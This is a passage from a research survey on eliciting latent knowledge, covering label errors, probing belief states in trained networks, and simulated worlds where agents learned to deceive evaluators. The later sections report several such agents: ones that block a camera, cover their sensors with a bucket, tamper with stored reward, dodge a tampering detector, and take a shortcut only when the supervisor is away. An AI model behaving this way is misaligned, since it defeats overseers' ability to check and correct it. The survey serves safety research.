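If b is zero or negative, even perfect data will not make training favor honesty. If b is positive, the tolerable error rate depends on how many examples the learner needs. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a reporter that needs only 10,000, so any rate well below 1 in 10,000 is clearly tolerable. If errors are independent, a dataset of that size has about a 90% chance of containing none at an error rate of 1 in 100,000, and a 37% chance at 1 in 10,000. More errors could be tolerable if the preference for honesty is strong, but nobody can rely on that before measuring that preference.

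For a billion examples, the same caution would require a rate of about one error in a billion. Christiano and colleagues consider this achievable with realistic levels of care and paranoia, though perhaps too expensive to apply to every example. For labels that people enter by hand, this requirement is less severe than it looks because it concerns systematic errors. If people occasionally press the wrong button at random, a reporter gains nothing by modeling them. The dangerous errors are those that many careful people would make for the same reason.

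The report proposes four remedies:

- **Penalize only clear mistakes.** The developers generate a second answer for comparison, and the reporter incurs a loss only if a human finds its own answer unambiguously worse. It then gains nothing by copying arbitrary habits in how people answer. Probabilities are awkward to judge this way, because if the diamond does stay in place, a forecast of 10% is not unambiguously worse than one of 90%.
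- **Train an AI critic.** The critic points out how a human's answer might be wrong. The human will often become unsure and give no label, which does no harm as long as enough confident labels remain.
- **Learn from fewer examples.** This raises the tolerable error rate, but some ways of speeding up learning could themselves favor the human simulator. The hardest cases may also need a lot of data, because the honest reporter is complicated there.
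- **Recheck surprising examples.** If a few labels decide which reporter training produces, those labels must have an unusually large influence on its answers in disagreement cases. Developers could look for them by examining the gradient of the loss, and then relabel or discard them.

The last remedy suits a simulated world particularly well. A researcher could plant 50 false labels among 10,000, run the search for influential examples, and count how many it finds. The search needs disagreement cases, which the log records. In a real vault, developers would first have to find some of these cases, without knowing whether they were typical.

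### What an experiment should vary

Error-free labels test the learner's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Labels with learnable errors test whether it copies mistakes. A researcher who used only flawed labels might mistake ordinary learning from bad data for a deeper tendency toward dishonesty. Testing with only perfect labels would not show whether the result holds when a few labels are wrong.

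A study should therefore run the same test at several error rates, including zero, and report the results separately. In the invented vault, the researcher could train separate reporters on sets of 10,000 episodes containing 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 learnable errors. If reporters stay honest with 10 errors but not with 100, the learner's preference for the direct translator is strong enough to outweigh somewhere between 10 and 100 wrong labels in this setup. That range is more informative than a single honesty score.

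The researcher should also vary how the errors are distributed. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that learn from examples they generate themselves, points out that errors independent of the input can leave the best solution unchanged even at substantial rates, while errors concentrated where the model already fails reinforce those failures. A vault study could compare 100 random errors, 100 errors behind the screen, and 100 errors in the episodes that an early version of the reporter got wrong. An adversary could choose a fourth set to do as much damage as possible. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) includes such an adversary among its models of label errors, along with teachers of unequal reliability.

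A reporter might answer honestly early in training and copy the labeler later, or the other way around, so a single test at the end could miss the change. *Learning under noisy supervision is governed by a feedback-truth gap* (2026) studies how far a learner's internal picture of its environment follows the feedback more than the truth. In the paper's simplest model, this gap is inevitable whenever the learner absorbs feedback faster than it works out the task's structure.

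In each run, the researcher can count how many of the labeler's mistakes the reporter repeats, including mistakes of a kind that was in its training data and mistakes of a kind that wasn't. If the reporter repeats only the familiar kind, it has learned some false labels. If it also repeats the unfamiliar kind, it has probably learned something more general about what fools the labeler, which makes it much closer to a human simulator.

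### Working out what the labeler believed

Developers might also accept that the labeler makes mistakes and try to account for them when interpreting the feedback. Lang and Forré propose modeling what evaluators believe happened, so that an AI system can learn their goals even from feedback on behavior they misunderstood. For instance, if someone praises a program because they missed a flaw in it, the praise is evidence that they like working code, not flawed code.

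Suppose an owner gives the vault 10 points after an episode in which the screen hides a theft. If the developers know the owner believed the diamond was safe, they can infer from this mistaken feedback that the true goal is a safe diamond, which is worth 10 points. If they took the feedback literally, they would conclude that an empty pedestal behind a screen is worth 10 points.

This doesn't always work. If the owner never suspects a screen in front of the camera, the scores will be the same whether the owner would consider it harmless or a serious breach. Lang and Forré analyze when such ambiguity disappears and when it remains. One of their examples is a two-by-two gridworld that the evaluator sees only from below.

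The practical difficulty is getting an accurate model of someone's beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large pretrained models to imitate those beliefs, but report no experiments. A simulated world with a Bayesian labeler would be a good place to start, because the researcher knows the labeler's exact beliefs. The researcher could give the learner a slightly wrong version, such as one in which the labeler expects one night in five to be quiet when it actually expects one in ten, and measure how large an error the method tolerates.

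Developers who build a good model of the labeler's beliefs to interpret feedback have also built most of a human simulator, the dishonest reporter that ELK tries to avoid. The model could still help them find episodes in which the labeler was probably fooled, if they have another source of information about the true state.

### Describing the labeler to the model

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues add a description of the evaluator to each training example. After training, they give the model a description of a better evaluator than any used in training. They hope the model will learn how feedback depends on the evaluator and then behave as the better one would want.

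In an experiment on political bias, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write responses from four editorial perspectives, two progressive and two conservative, and trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on them. One version was given the correct perspective with each example, another was given shuffled perspectives, and a third was given none. The researchers then tested all three on 1,350 new pairs of prompts, telling the first two that the evaluator was unbiased, a description absent from training. A related Claude model judged 64.8% of the response pairs even-handed for the version trained with correct perspectives, compared with 49.4% for the one trained with shuffled perspectives and 49.8% for the one trained without any.

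The original Llama model, given the same unbiased instruction but no further training, scored 82.0%. The method thus undid part of the damage from the biased examples, because the model had already learned some concept of "unbiased". A predictor trained only on pictures of a vault would have no such concept.

The other experiment was closer to the reporting problem because every answer was objectively right or wrong. A model, Qwen2.5-7B, had to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for accepting one, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. It earned at least 1 point for accepting a right answer and nothing for rejecting one. Each problem came with a description that gave the evaluator's "suggestibility" as a percentage, from 33% for the lowest s to 100% for the highest.

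Since s averaged 1, a model that couldn't see the percentage had nothing to gain on average by rejecting wrong answers. Honesty and flattery were tied, much as the direct translator and human simulator are under flawless labels. After training, the researchers set the percentage to 0, which the model had never seen. Results are averages over nine runs:

| Version | Wrongly accepted answers | Accuracy |
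|---|---|---|
| No description | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |

About half of the users' answers were wrong, and the two columns nearly add up to 100%, so the first column appears to be a share of all problems. If so, the untrained model accepted almost every wrong answer. The average for correct descriptions covers nine runs, of which six learned to follow the percentage and three stayed sycophantic.

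The success is less relevant to ELK than it seems. Half the time, when s was below 1, training directly rewarded the model for rejecting wrong answers, which required the researchers to know which answers were wrong. The vault's owner has no comparable feedback for episodes that fool every available evaluator.

A vault experiment could remove this help. The researcher would train a reporter on answers from labelers with one, two and three cameras, describe each labeler in the input, and then ask the reporter to answer as someone who sees everything would. The test episodes would contain tampering that defeats all three cameras. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* raises the possibility that a model will interpret an unfamiliar description in terms of the real evaluators from its training. Such a reporter would answer like a labeler with a fourth camera, and would miss the theft if that camera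 did.

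## Does the model know the state that the simulation logged?

A reporter may report that a stolen diamond is safe because the predictor did not infer the theft. The pictures and actions may have contained too little evidence for anyone to infer it, or the predictor may have failed to use the evidence. To distinguish either case from dishonesty, a researcher needs to know first what the predictor could have inferred, and then what it did infer.

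### What the evidence justifies

The belief state is the probability distribution over true states that the available observations and actions justify. Jiang (2025), in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States*, writes it as

b(s | τ) = P(s_t = s | τ_t = τ),

where τ is the history of observations and actions up to step t, and s is a possible true state at that step.

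Take another invented vault, in which a thief strikes in 30% of episodes and always leaves a fake, so that every picture shows a diamond. The camera feed flickers in 90% of thefts and in 10% of other episodes. In 1,000 episodes, the expected counts are:

| | Theft | No theft | Share with a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flicker | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| No flicker | 30 | 630 | 4.5% |

After a flicker, the probability that the diamond is gone is therefore 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. If the predictor has learned these frequencies, an honest reporter gives 79% after every flicker, whatever the log records for that episode. A reporter that has to pick one answer should say "gone", which will be an honest answer even in the 70 of the 340 episodes with a flicker where it is wrong.

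In the 30 thefts without a flicker, the log records a theft and the labeler sees a diamond, so these episodes count as disagreement cases. But the evidence favors "safe", and a direct translator and a human simulator would both give that answer. Including many such episodes in the test makes an honest reporter look like an imitator.

The episodes with a flicker are more useful. Suppose the labeler doesn't know that flickers go with thefts and always puts the chance of theft at 30%. After a flicker, a direct translator reports 79% and a human simulator 30%. The researcher can score each report against the log by squaring its difference from the outcome, counting a theft as 1 and no theft as 0. Over the 340 episodes, the direct translator's average error is 0.16 and the human simulator's is 0.41. A reporter that always reports 100% gets 0.21, and no fixed report has a lower error than 79%.

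That holds only if the researcher scores all 340 episodes. If the researcher kept only the 270 in which the log records a theft, the overconfident reporter would get a perfect score and the honest one would look underconfident. The researcher should select test episodes based on what the predictor could observe.

In a small world, a program can compute exactly the belief state that an ideal Bayesian observer with the right model of the world would have. In a large one, it could run the simulation many times, discard the runs whose observations don't match, and count the true states in the rest. Jiang notes that the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the length of the episode, so researchers usually have to approximate. Jiang's method for choosing between two approximations relies on each logged state being a random draw from the correct belief state for its history. The researcher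 trains a small classifier to distinguish states drawn from the two candidates, then keeps the candidate whose states get scores most like those of the logged states. With thousands of log entries, the researcher can therefore show that 79% was the right report, which isn't possible with only one.

The belief state describes what an ideal observer would believe, and a real predictor may do worse. If the predictor gives the flickers too little weight and arrives at 60%, the honest report is 60%.

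### When a predictor has reason to track a hidden fact

Training rewards the predictor for forecasting observations, so it rewards keeping track of a hidden fact only if that fact changes what the camera shows later. For example, keeping track of a diamond behind a screen improves the forecasts if screens sometimes tear, but not if they never do, because the pictures are then the same whether the diamond is there or not.

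In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) group histories into the same class, called a causal state, if they give the same probabilities for everything observed afterwards. They prove that these classes are the smallest representation that still allows the best possible prediction. Shalizi, in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, adds that any other summary of the past that predicts equally well determines the causal state. A perfect predictor must therefore preserve every distinction that affects later observations, but can drop the rest.

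*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any summary of the history that is as good as the full history for predicting the future. By that definition, a belief state need not include what happened to a diamond behind a permanent screen. Jiang's definition does include a probability for it, though the predictor may never need that probability.

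The benefit of tracking the diamond can also be too small to have much effect on training. Suppose half of the screened episodes contain a theft, which a good predictor can infer from the actions, and the screen tears in 1% of all screened episodes. When the screen tears, a predictor that knows whether the diamond is still there can forecast what will be revealed with certainty, instead of giving each outcome a probability of one half. This saves it one bit of loss, or an average of 0.01 bits per screened episode. A network with limited capacity may reduce its loss more by improving its forecasts of something more common. A researcher who wants the predictor to know about the diamond should make the screens tear often enough in training for this knowledge to matter, while keeping many test episodes in which they stay intact.

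Predicting what the camera will show requires information about tampering, but not always about what the tampering hides. Christiano and colleagues point out that if a predictor expects the camera to show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, its inferences must somehow reflect the tampering. In the gridworld vault, a predictor that failed to register the screen would forecast a robber walking into view. If the screen never falls, the predictor still has to register it but has no need to work out what the robber does behind it. "Is the camera showing the room?" is therefore a fairer question than "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", and a "no" would be enough for the owner to reject the plan.

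Christiano and colleagues' informal criteria for knowledge lead to a similar conclusion. Under these criteria, a feature of the model's computation should track the fact and thereby lower the loss. The question should be an unambiguous one about the world, with two very different answers. The fact should have observable effects that people roughly understand, and the model should understand how people talk about it. Finally, the model's output must do significantly better on the individual episode than it would have done if the answer it failed to give had been false.

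In a simulated world, unlike in reality, the researcher can check this by returning the diamond to the pedestal, replaying the episode with the same random numbers, and measuring how much worse the original forecast does. It does much worse if the screen is torn but exactly as well if the screen is permanent, so in the permanent case the criteria give no strong reason to say that the predictor knew the diamond was missing. Christiano and colleagues don't treat these criteria as necessary conditions, and they leave the final decision to human judgment.

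### Belief states inside trained networks

A predictor may fail to track a hidden fact even when tracking it would help it predict. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in networks trained only to predict the next symbol in a sequence. The sequences came from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol with each move.

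One of their illustrations is a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the machine is in its cycle gives each of the three positions a probability of one third. If the next digit is a 1, it came either from the "1" position, which always emits a 1, or from the random position, which does so half the time. The odds are two to one in favor of the former. The machine then moves on, so the random position comes next with probability 2/3 and the "0" position with probability 1/3. In general, if η is the current belief state as a row of probabilities, and T^(x) is the matrix of probabilities of emitting x and moving from one state to another, the new belief state after seeing x is

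η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

If a 0 follows the 1, the machine is equally likely to be at the "0" or the "1" position. The next digit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it was at the start, but now that digit will reveal exactly where the machine is. The belief states at these two points give the same forecast for the next digit but different forecasts for later ones.

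Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from such machines. They looked for a linear map from the network's internal activity to the correct belief state. For one machine with three hidden states, the belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and a linear map from 64 numbers of internal activity closely reproduced that fractal. The fractal emerged gradually over training. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the picture collapsed to a point.

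Another machine emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between these states in the network with the actual distances between them. The fit had an R² of 0.95 (1 is perfect), but only 0.31 when they used the distances between next-bit forecasts instead. The network had therefore kept distinctions that its next output didn't need. Some of these distinctions were missing from the last layer, and they appeared clearly only when the researchers read all the layers together, so a reporter attached to the last layer alone could have missed them.

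*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, have the same geometry. Large models trained on ordinary text can also develop it while reading a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them new. The language models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters, then leveled off. From the last 5,000 positions, linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes trained on shuffled or random belief states scored very low.

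These results are good evidence that learning to predict can produce a belief state where one is useful. But Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, and each process had only a few hidden states.

### Objects that video models lose

Video is closer to the vault, and the evidence from video models is much less favorable. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* describes tests of V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. Its encoder turns visible video into an internal representation, and its predictor fills in the representation of regions that are hidden from the encoder. The researchers rendered pairs of scenes in which a ball enters a hidden region and either keeps moving or vanishes, with everything outside the region identical. They then checked which of the two scenes the predictor's output resembled more.

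In one version of the model, the output was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases just after the ball went out of sight, but in none 0.27 seconds later. A linear probe could perfectly read the presence of a visible ball from the encoder, so the encoder wasn't the problem. The predictor did better when the researchers also hid most of the rest of the picture, as in its original training. With this masking, one of the three sizes of the model kept track of the ball for 1.1 seconds.

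In another test, a box closed over the ball. For the next 3.5 seconds, a probe applied to the encoder's representation of the box detected whether the ball was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy. The same probe detected the ball in the predictor's output in 2% of scenes after half a second, and in none after that. A report that the box was empty would have been wrong according to the log but consistent with the predictor's output.

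Another 3,000 training steps on scenes in which boxes later opened raised the figure from nearly zero to 100%, as one would expect if predictors track what later observations reveal. But in the test without a box, a predictor trained this way often kept predicting the ball in the hidden region even when the end of the clip showed that the ball was gone. It had learned a strong expectation that hidden objects persist, rather than a belief state that responds properly to evidence.

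Other video models have similar difficulties. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari, 2026) tested whether processes such as pouring water and melting ice continue in generated video while an object blocks the view or the camera turns away. It found that current models have trouble separating what happens from what is visible.

Physical quantities are easier to find. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied three models that generate video by gradually removing noise. They passed existing videos backward through the generation process and trained linear probes on the internal activity. For clips of a simulated ball in flight, the probes recovered its initial position with an R² of at least 0.99 and its initial velocity with an R² of at least 0.88. In the best of the three models, probes could also tell physically possible videos from impossible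 ones with 81% accuracy on average. But the ball was in view, so the model could compute its velocity from the pictures, which makes this an easier test than probing for a fact hidden behind a screen.

Accurate forecasts don't guarantee that a predictor represents the quantity the labeler asks about. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it on a few examples to output the gravitational force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the sample of solar systems. A wrong answer about force from such a model would be weak evidence of dishonesty.

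### What a ceiling reporter can prove

The ceiling reporter in the gridworld vault, which was trained on the log, got 960 of 1,000 disagreement cases right, but it could compute those answers itself with little computation. The robber reaches the pedestal at step 7, so the diamond is safe if the cage comes down before then. If the predictor's internal activity contains a copy of the controller's actions, the ceiling reporter only has to check six of them, which even a linear probe can do by adding six numbers. Christiano and colleagues raise the same concern on a larger scale. They write that where a human concept is a very complicated function of the model's internals, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that evaluators are looking for.

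In the V-JEPA 2 tests, for example, the probe trained on the encoder's output almost never found the ball in the predictor's output, but a new probe trained on the predictor's output separated scenes with a ball in the box from scenes without one with 99% to 100% accuracy. Information about the ball had reached the predictor's output, although that output did not represent a ball inside the box. A researcher who had only the new probe's score would have concluded that the predictor knew the ball was in the box.

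Balcells and colleagues found a milder form of the problem. They fed the language models sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before, and trained probes to recover the belief states of the original, more complex process. The probes scored surprisingly high for three of the four processes the team examined most closely, when they should have scored low. The original sequences still gave higher scores in most cases, and this difference is better evidence than the raw scores.

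Research on the board game Othello shows why a readable state may not be the state a model relies on. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models to predict moves from earlier moves, and recovered the board layout from the models' internal features with up to 99% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues instead gave Othello models small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. The models tended to treat different boards alike if they had the same legal next moves. Both findings can be true, because a model can encode the full board without relying on it for a new task. A reporter is also a new output trained on limited examples, so it may rely on whatever feature is easiest to learn, even if the full state is readable.

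The simplest way to narrow down what a high ceiling score means is to train the same probe on the predictor's raw inputs. Esmati and colleagues did this for physical plausibility and got 50%, which is chance, so the network's own computation must have made the information readable. In the gridworld vault, this control would give nearly 100%, which would show that the test is too easy. The researcher could fix this by having each use of the cage lever flip the cage between up and down. The cage's position at step 7 would then depend on whether the number of earlier flips is odd or even, which no linear probe can reliably compute from the list of actions. If a linear probe can read the position from the predictor, the predictor has probably computed it.

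The size of the probe matters because a large probe can work out the state itself. A researcher can start with a linear probe and add capacity step by step. If accuracy is high from the start, the state is easy to read from the model's activations. If accuracy rises only when the probe is large enough to solve the problem from raw inputs, it comes from the probe rather than the model. A low score from a small probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the information, which may be in another layer or in a form the probe cannot read.

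An untrained predictor with random weights is another useful comparison, because it passes on a scrambled copy of its inputs without having learned anything about the vault. A predictor trained in a world where the screen never falls would be more informative. It learns about robbers, cages and screens, but tracking the hidden diamond wouldn't improve its predictions, because the diamond never reappears. If the ceiling reporter does equally well on these two predictors and the original, its score doesn't depend on whether the predictor tracks the diamond.

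None of these controls shows that the predictor uses what the probe reads. Testing this requires editing the internal activity and seeing whether the forecasts change. Balcells and colleagues used linear regression to find which part of the activity corresponded to each belief state. They subtracted the part for the current belief, added the part for another, and compared the model's next forecast with the one the new belief implied. Edits in the last third of the layers worked best. After these edits, the forecasts matched the new belief about as closely as the unedited model's forecasts matched the original one. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. The researchers could not establish whether the edits changed anything beyond the next forecast.

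In the vault, the researcher would change the activity from "gone" to "safe" while the screen is up, then have the predictor forecast the picture after the screen falls. If the diamond appears in the forecast, the predictor was relying on that activity. If nothing changes, the edit may have been in the wrong place. Balcells and colleagues found that later layers apparently undid edits made in early ones, and Esmati and colleagues found that disturbing the layers where physical plausibility was easiest to read did not do the most damage. A successful edit is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. If edits change the forecast and reporter B still calls nearly every stolen diamond safe, we can no longer explain B's answers by saying that the predictor didn't know the diamonds were gone.

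## In which simulated worlds have agents learned to fool their evaluator?

In the invented vaults, the controller raises the screen because a researcher programmed it to. Since 2015, researchers have also built simulated worlds in which an agent benefits from misleading its evaluator, and have trained agents there to see whether they would discover this. These agents act instead of answering questions, but their worlds resemble a test of honest reporting because the researcher can log the true state and the evaluator sees less of it.

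### A block in front of the camera

Stuart Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015) describes a robot that pushes six blocks around a grid of 5 rows and 7 columns. The bottom right corner is a hole, and the designer wants the robot to push one block into it and then stop. A camera in the bottom left corner looks along the bottom row into the hole, and a program switches the robot off as soon as the camera shows a block in the hole.

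The robot receives a reward of 1 at the end if there is a block in the hole. But the world is noisy, so each block triggers the reward with a probability of only 0.99. With two blocks the probability is 1 − 0.01² = 0.9999, and with all six it is 0.999999999999. The other five blocks add just under 0.01 to the expected reward, so pushing them in is worthwhile if the penalty for each step is very small. The robot can push one block into the bottom row, where it obstructs the camera's view, then push the other five into the hole, and finally push in the obstructing block. The camera then shows a block in the hole and the program switches the robot off, as the designer intended.

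*DQN agent in toy control problem* documents a running version of this thought experiment, built by the writer Gwern and a programmer known as FeepingCreature. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns from experience how much reward to expect from each move. The network received the whole board, including everything outside the camera's view. Gwern lowered the probability to 0.8 because learning was very slow at 0.99. In this version, each block disappears when it reaches the hole and has its own chance of earning a point, so six blocks earn 4.8 points on average and one block earns 0.8. The trick gains several points, compared with one hundredth of a point in Armstrong's version.

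The agent seemed to learn to push a block into the hole within 3,000 actions, and by 30,000 it seemed to have learned to push one into the bottom row first. In *AI Risk Demos*, Gwern estimates that it discovered the full strategy after perhaps 100,000 trials. These figures come from watching a demonstration, not from measurements over many runs.

Camera Dropbox is a later version of this world with two boxes. The episode ends if the camera shows a box entering the hole. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, so it does best by blocking the camera and pushing both boxes into the hole. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) used this world to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with its own method. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that lead to reward, including reward that comes much later. MONA's method counts only the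 immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so an agent trained this way has no reason to do it unless the overseer approves.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the published data that the ordinary agent exploited the camera 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for the other agent. The overseer's estimates came from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that already solved the task as intended, which the owner of a real vault might not have. When Heath replaced these estimates with those of trained classifiers, the best agent never exploited the camera but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Those runs were very short, so the agents may have learned too little.

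### Tomatoes that only look watered

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper from Google's DeepMind, presents a set of small gridworlds for testing whether agents behave safely. Each world has a reward function, which the agent learns from, and a performance function, which it never observes. The performance function measures what the designers actually want, so it corresponds to the truth function in a reporting test.

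In one of these worlds, the agent waters tomatoes by walking onto their cells, and each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, while the performance function counts those that actually are watered. When the agent stands on the cell with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered, so it gets the maximum reward while the plants dry out.

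Leike and colleagues found that two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, learned to alter their observations instead of watering tomatoes. They trained each algorithm 20 times, for 1 million steps per run, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs.

This is a poor setting for eliciting latent knowledge, because the bucket also hides the tomatoes' true state from the agent. A tomato that the agent watered k steps ago is still watered with probability 0.97^k, about one half after 23 steps. An honest agent could report only this probability. The agents used networks without memory, so they could hardly have kept track of k.

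The agents also had no way to know that the designers would object. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent is supposed to tell the bucket from an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant. In *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, a post announcing the work, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) called the failures unsurprising because nobody had designed the agents to solve these problems.

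Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the same worlds to text and gave them to language models. In the tomato world, the models scored as follows on average over 100 episodes of at most 50 steps:

| Model | Tomatoes that looked watered (observed reward) | Tomatoes that were watered (hidden score) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
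| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

The maximum is about 55 for the observed reward and 15 for the hidden score, so none of the models came close to fully exploiting the bucket. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but did not describe the task, so some of the gap may come from models that stepped into the bucket without understanding it. Çağatan and Zhao tested the effect of naming the goal in only one world, a boat race, where it raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. That is still well below the 48.42 that the Thinking version reached without being told the goal.

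A gap between the two scores can also be misleading. In the "absent supervisor" world, a shortcut crosses a tile that loses the agent 30 points if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. The hidden score deducts the 30 points every time. The average gap is therefore 15 points both for an agent that takes the shortcut only when the supervisor is away and for one that always takes it. Without any training in this world, GPT-5-mini scored 28.09 observed and 13.39 hidden, a gap of almost 15, and Çağatan and Zhao report that it took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. After reinforcement learning, a 14-billion-parameter model scored about 40 observed and 25 hidden. The gap was still about 15, but the observed score was near the maximum, which suggests that this model had learned to use the shortcut mainly when the supervisor was away.

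Good scores also need careful interpretation. In a world that tests whether agents avoid being shut down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a nearly perfect hidden score because it mistook the shutdown tile for an item to collect. It walked straight onto the tile and concluded that the item "must have been picked up."

### The hand in front of the object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the system behind the simulated robot hand that fooled its human evaluators. OpenAI developed the system jointly with DeepMind. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked closer to the goal. The system fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the robot on it. Learning a backflip took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the evaluator's time.

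When the goal was to grasp an object, some robots learned to put the hand between the object and the camera so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. A physics engine has to compute where both are, so the true state was available, but the evaluators saw only the video. Nothing covered the lens or altered the feed, and the evaluators were wrong only because they misjudged depth. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, which they could do only because they had noticed the mistake. OpenAI doesn't report how often it occurred.

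*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* describes a gridworld experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2024) in which the overseer, a program, could not tell whether the agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad. Even a careful person in its place would have had no clues to use. The agent learned to approach the ghost.

### A reward that the agent can pick up

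Most simulated worlds send the reward to the learning algorithm through a channel that the agent can't touch. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) removes this protection. Its agent collects apples in a 3D world built in the Unity game engine. The program stores the reward as the distance between two blocks in that world, and the learning algorithm reads it from there. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. The researchers evaluate the agent using the true reward, which they compute from the simulation's state.

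Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, measured how often agents tampered with blocks that stored a value. In their task, small apples are worth 1 point and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the value read from the blocks ever differed from the value written to them by more than 10. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around.

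Their remedy, decoupled approval, uses a supervisor who scores single actions by how good their long-term consequences will be. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from that answer.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to gather an apple, which has a true approval of 1, or move a block, which has a true approval of 0. Moving the block also adds 10 to the stored score. If the agent asks about the action it takes, moving the block appears to score 10 and gathering the apple 1. Under decoupled approval, the extra 10 points appear in half of the answers about each action. The apple then averages 6 and the block 5, so the apple keeps its 1-point advantage.

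The general proof is short. Let k be the action the agent asks about, d(k) the true approval, and c the amount that tampering adds. One version of the method, which adjusts the policy π directly, changes its parameters on average in proportion to

E[(d(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[d(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)].

The two factors at the end separate because c depends on the action taken, which is independent of k. The average of ∇log π(k) is always zero, so the term with c disappears.

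The results were:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
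| True reward through a protected channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Even the agent with a protected reward disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, though it had nothing to gain from them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the mechanism working. They recommend comparing an agent with a baseline and looking at its task performance as well as the corrupted values.

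The tampering detector bears most directly on honest reporting. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labeled episodes with and without tampering, which are easy to collect in a simulated world. The network detected every episode with tampering by a separate ordinary agent, and it never ended an episode of the agent with the protected reward. They then trained an agent with the network's output as a penalty in its reward, and ended any episode in which the estimated probability of tampering exceeded 0.5. This agent learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered without triggering the cutoff in 46% of episodes.

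A reporter in a real vault would face similar pressure if the search procedure selected plans that the reporter called safe. High accuracy on a fixed set of disagreement cases wouldn't show that the reporter would stay accurate under such a search. In a simulated world, the researcher could run the search against the reporter and use the log to count the selected plans that lose the diamond.

Decoupled approval would not be enough for the vault, because its proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every answer. A screen that hides a theft can change the supervisor's opinion of some actions more than others. In the experiments, the supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards.

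### Why partial observation rewards deception

Trained agents show that optimization can find these tricks. Lang and colleagues proved that when feedback based on partial observations leads to a worse policy, the errors must take at least one of two forms. For any policy, let J be the average true value of its episodes and J_obs the average value that the labeler believes they have. Let O be the average overestimation error and U the average underestimation error, as defined for the invented vault. In every episode, the believed value minus the true value equals the overestimation minus the underestimation, so

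J_obs = J + O − U.

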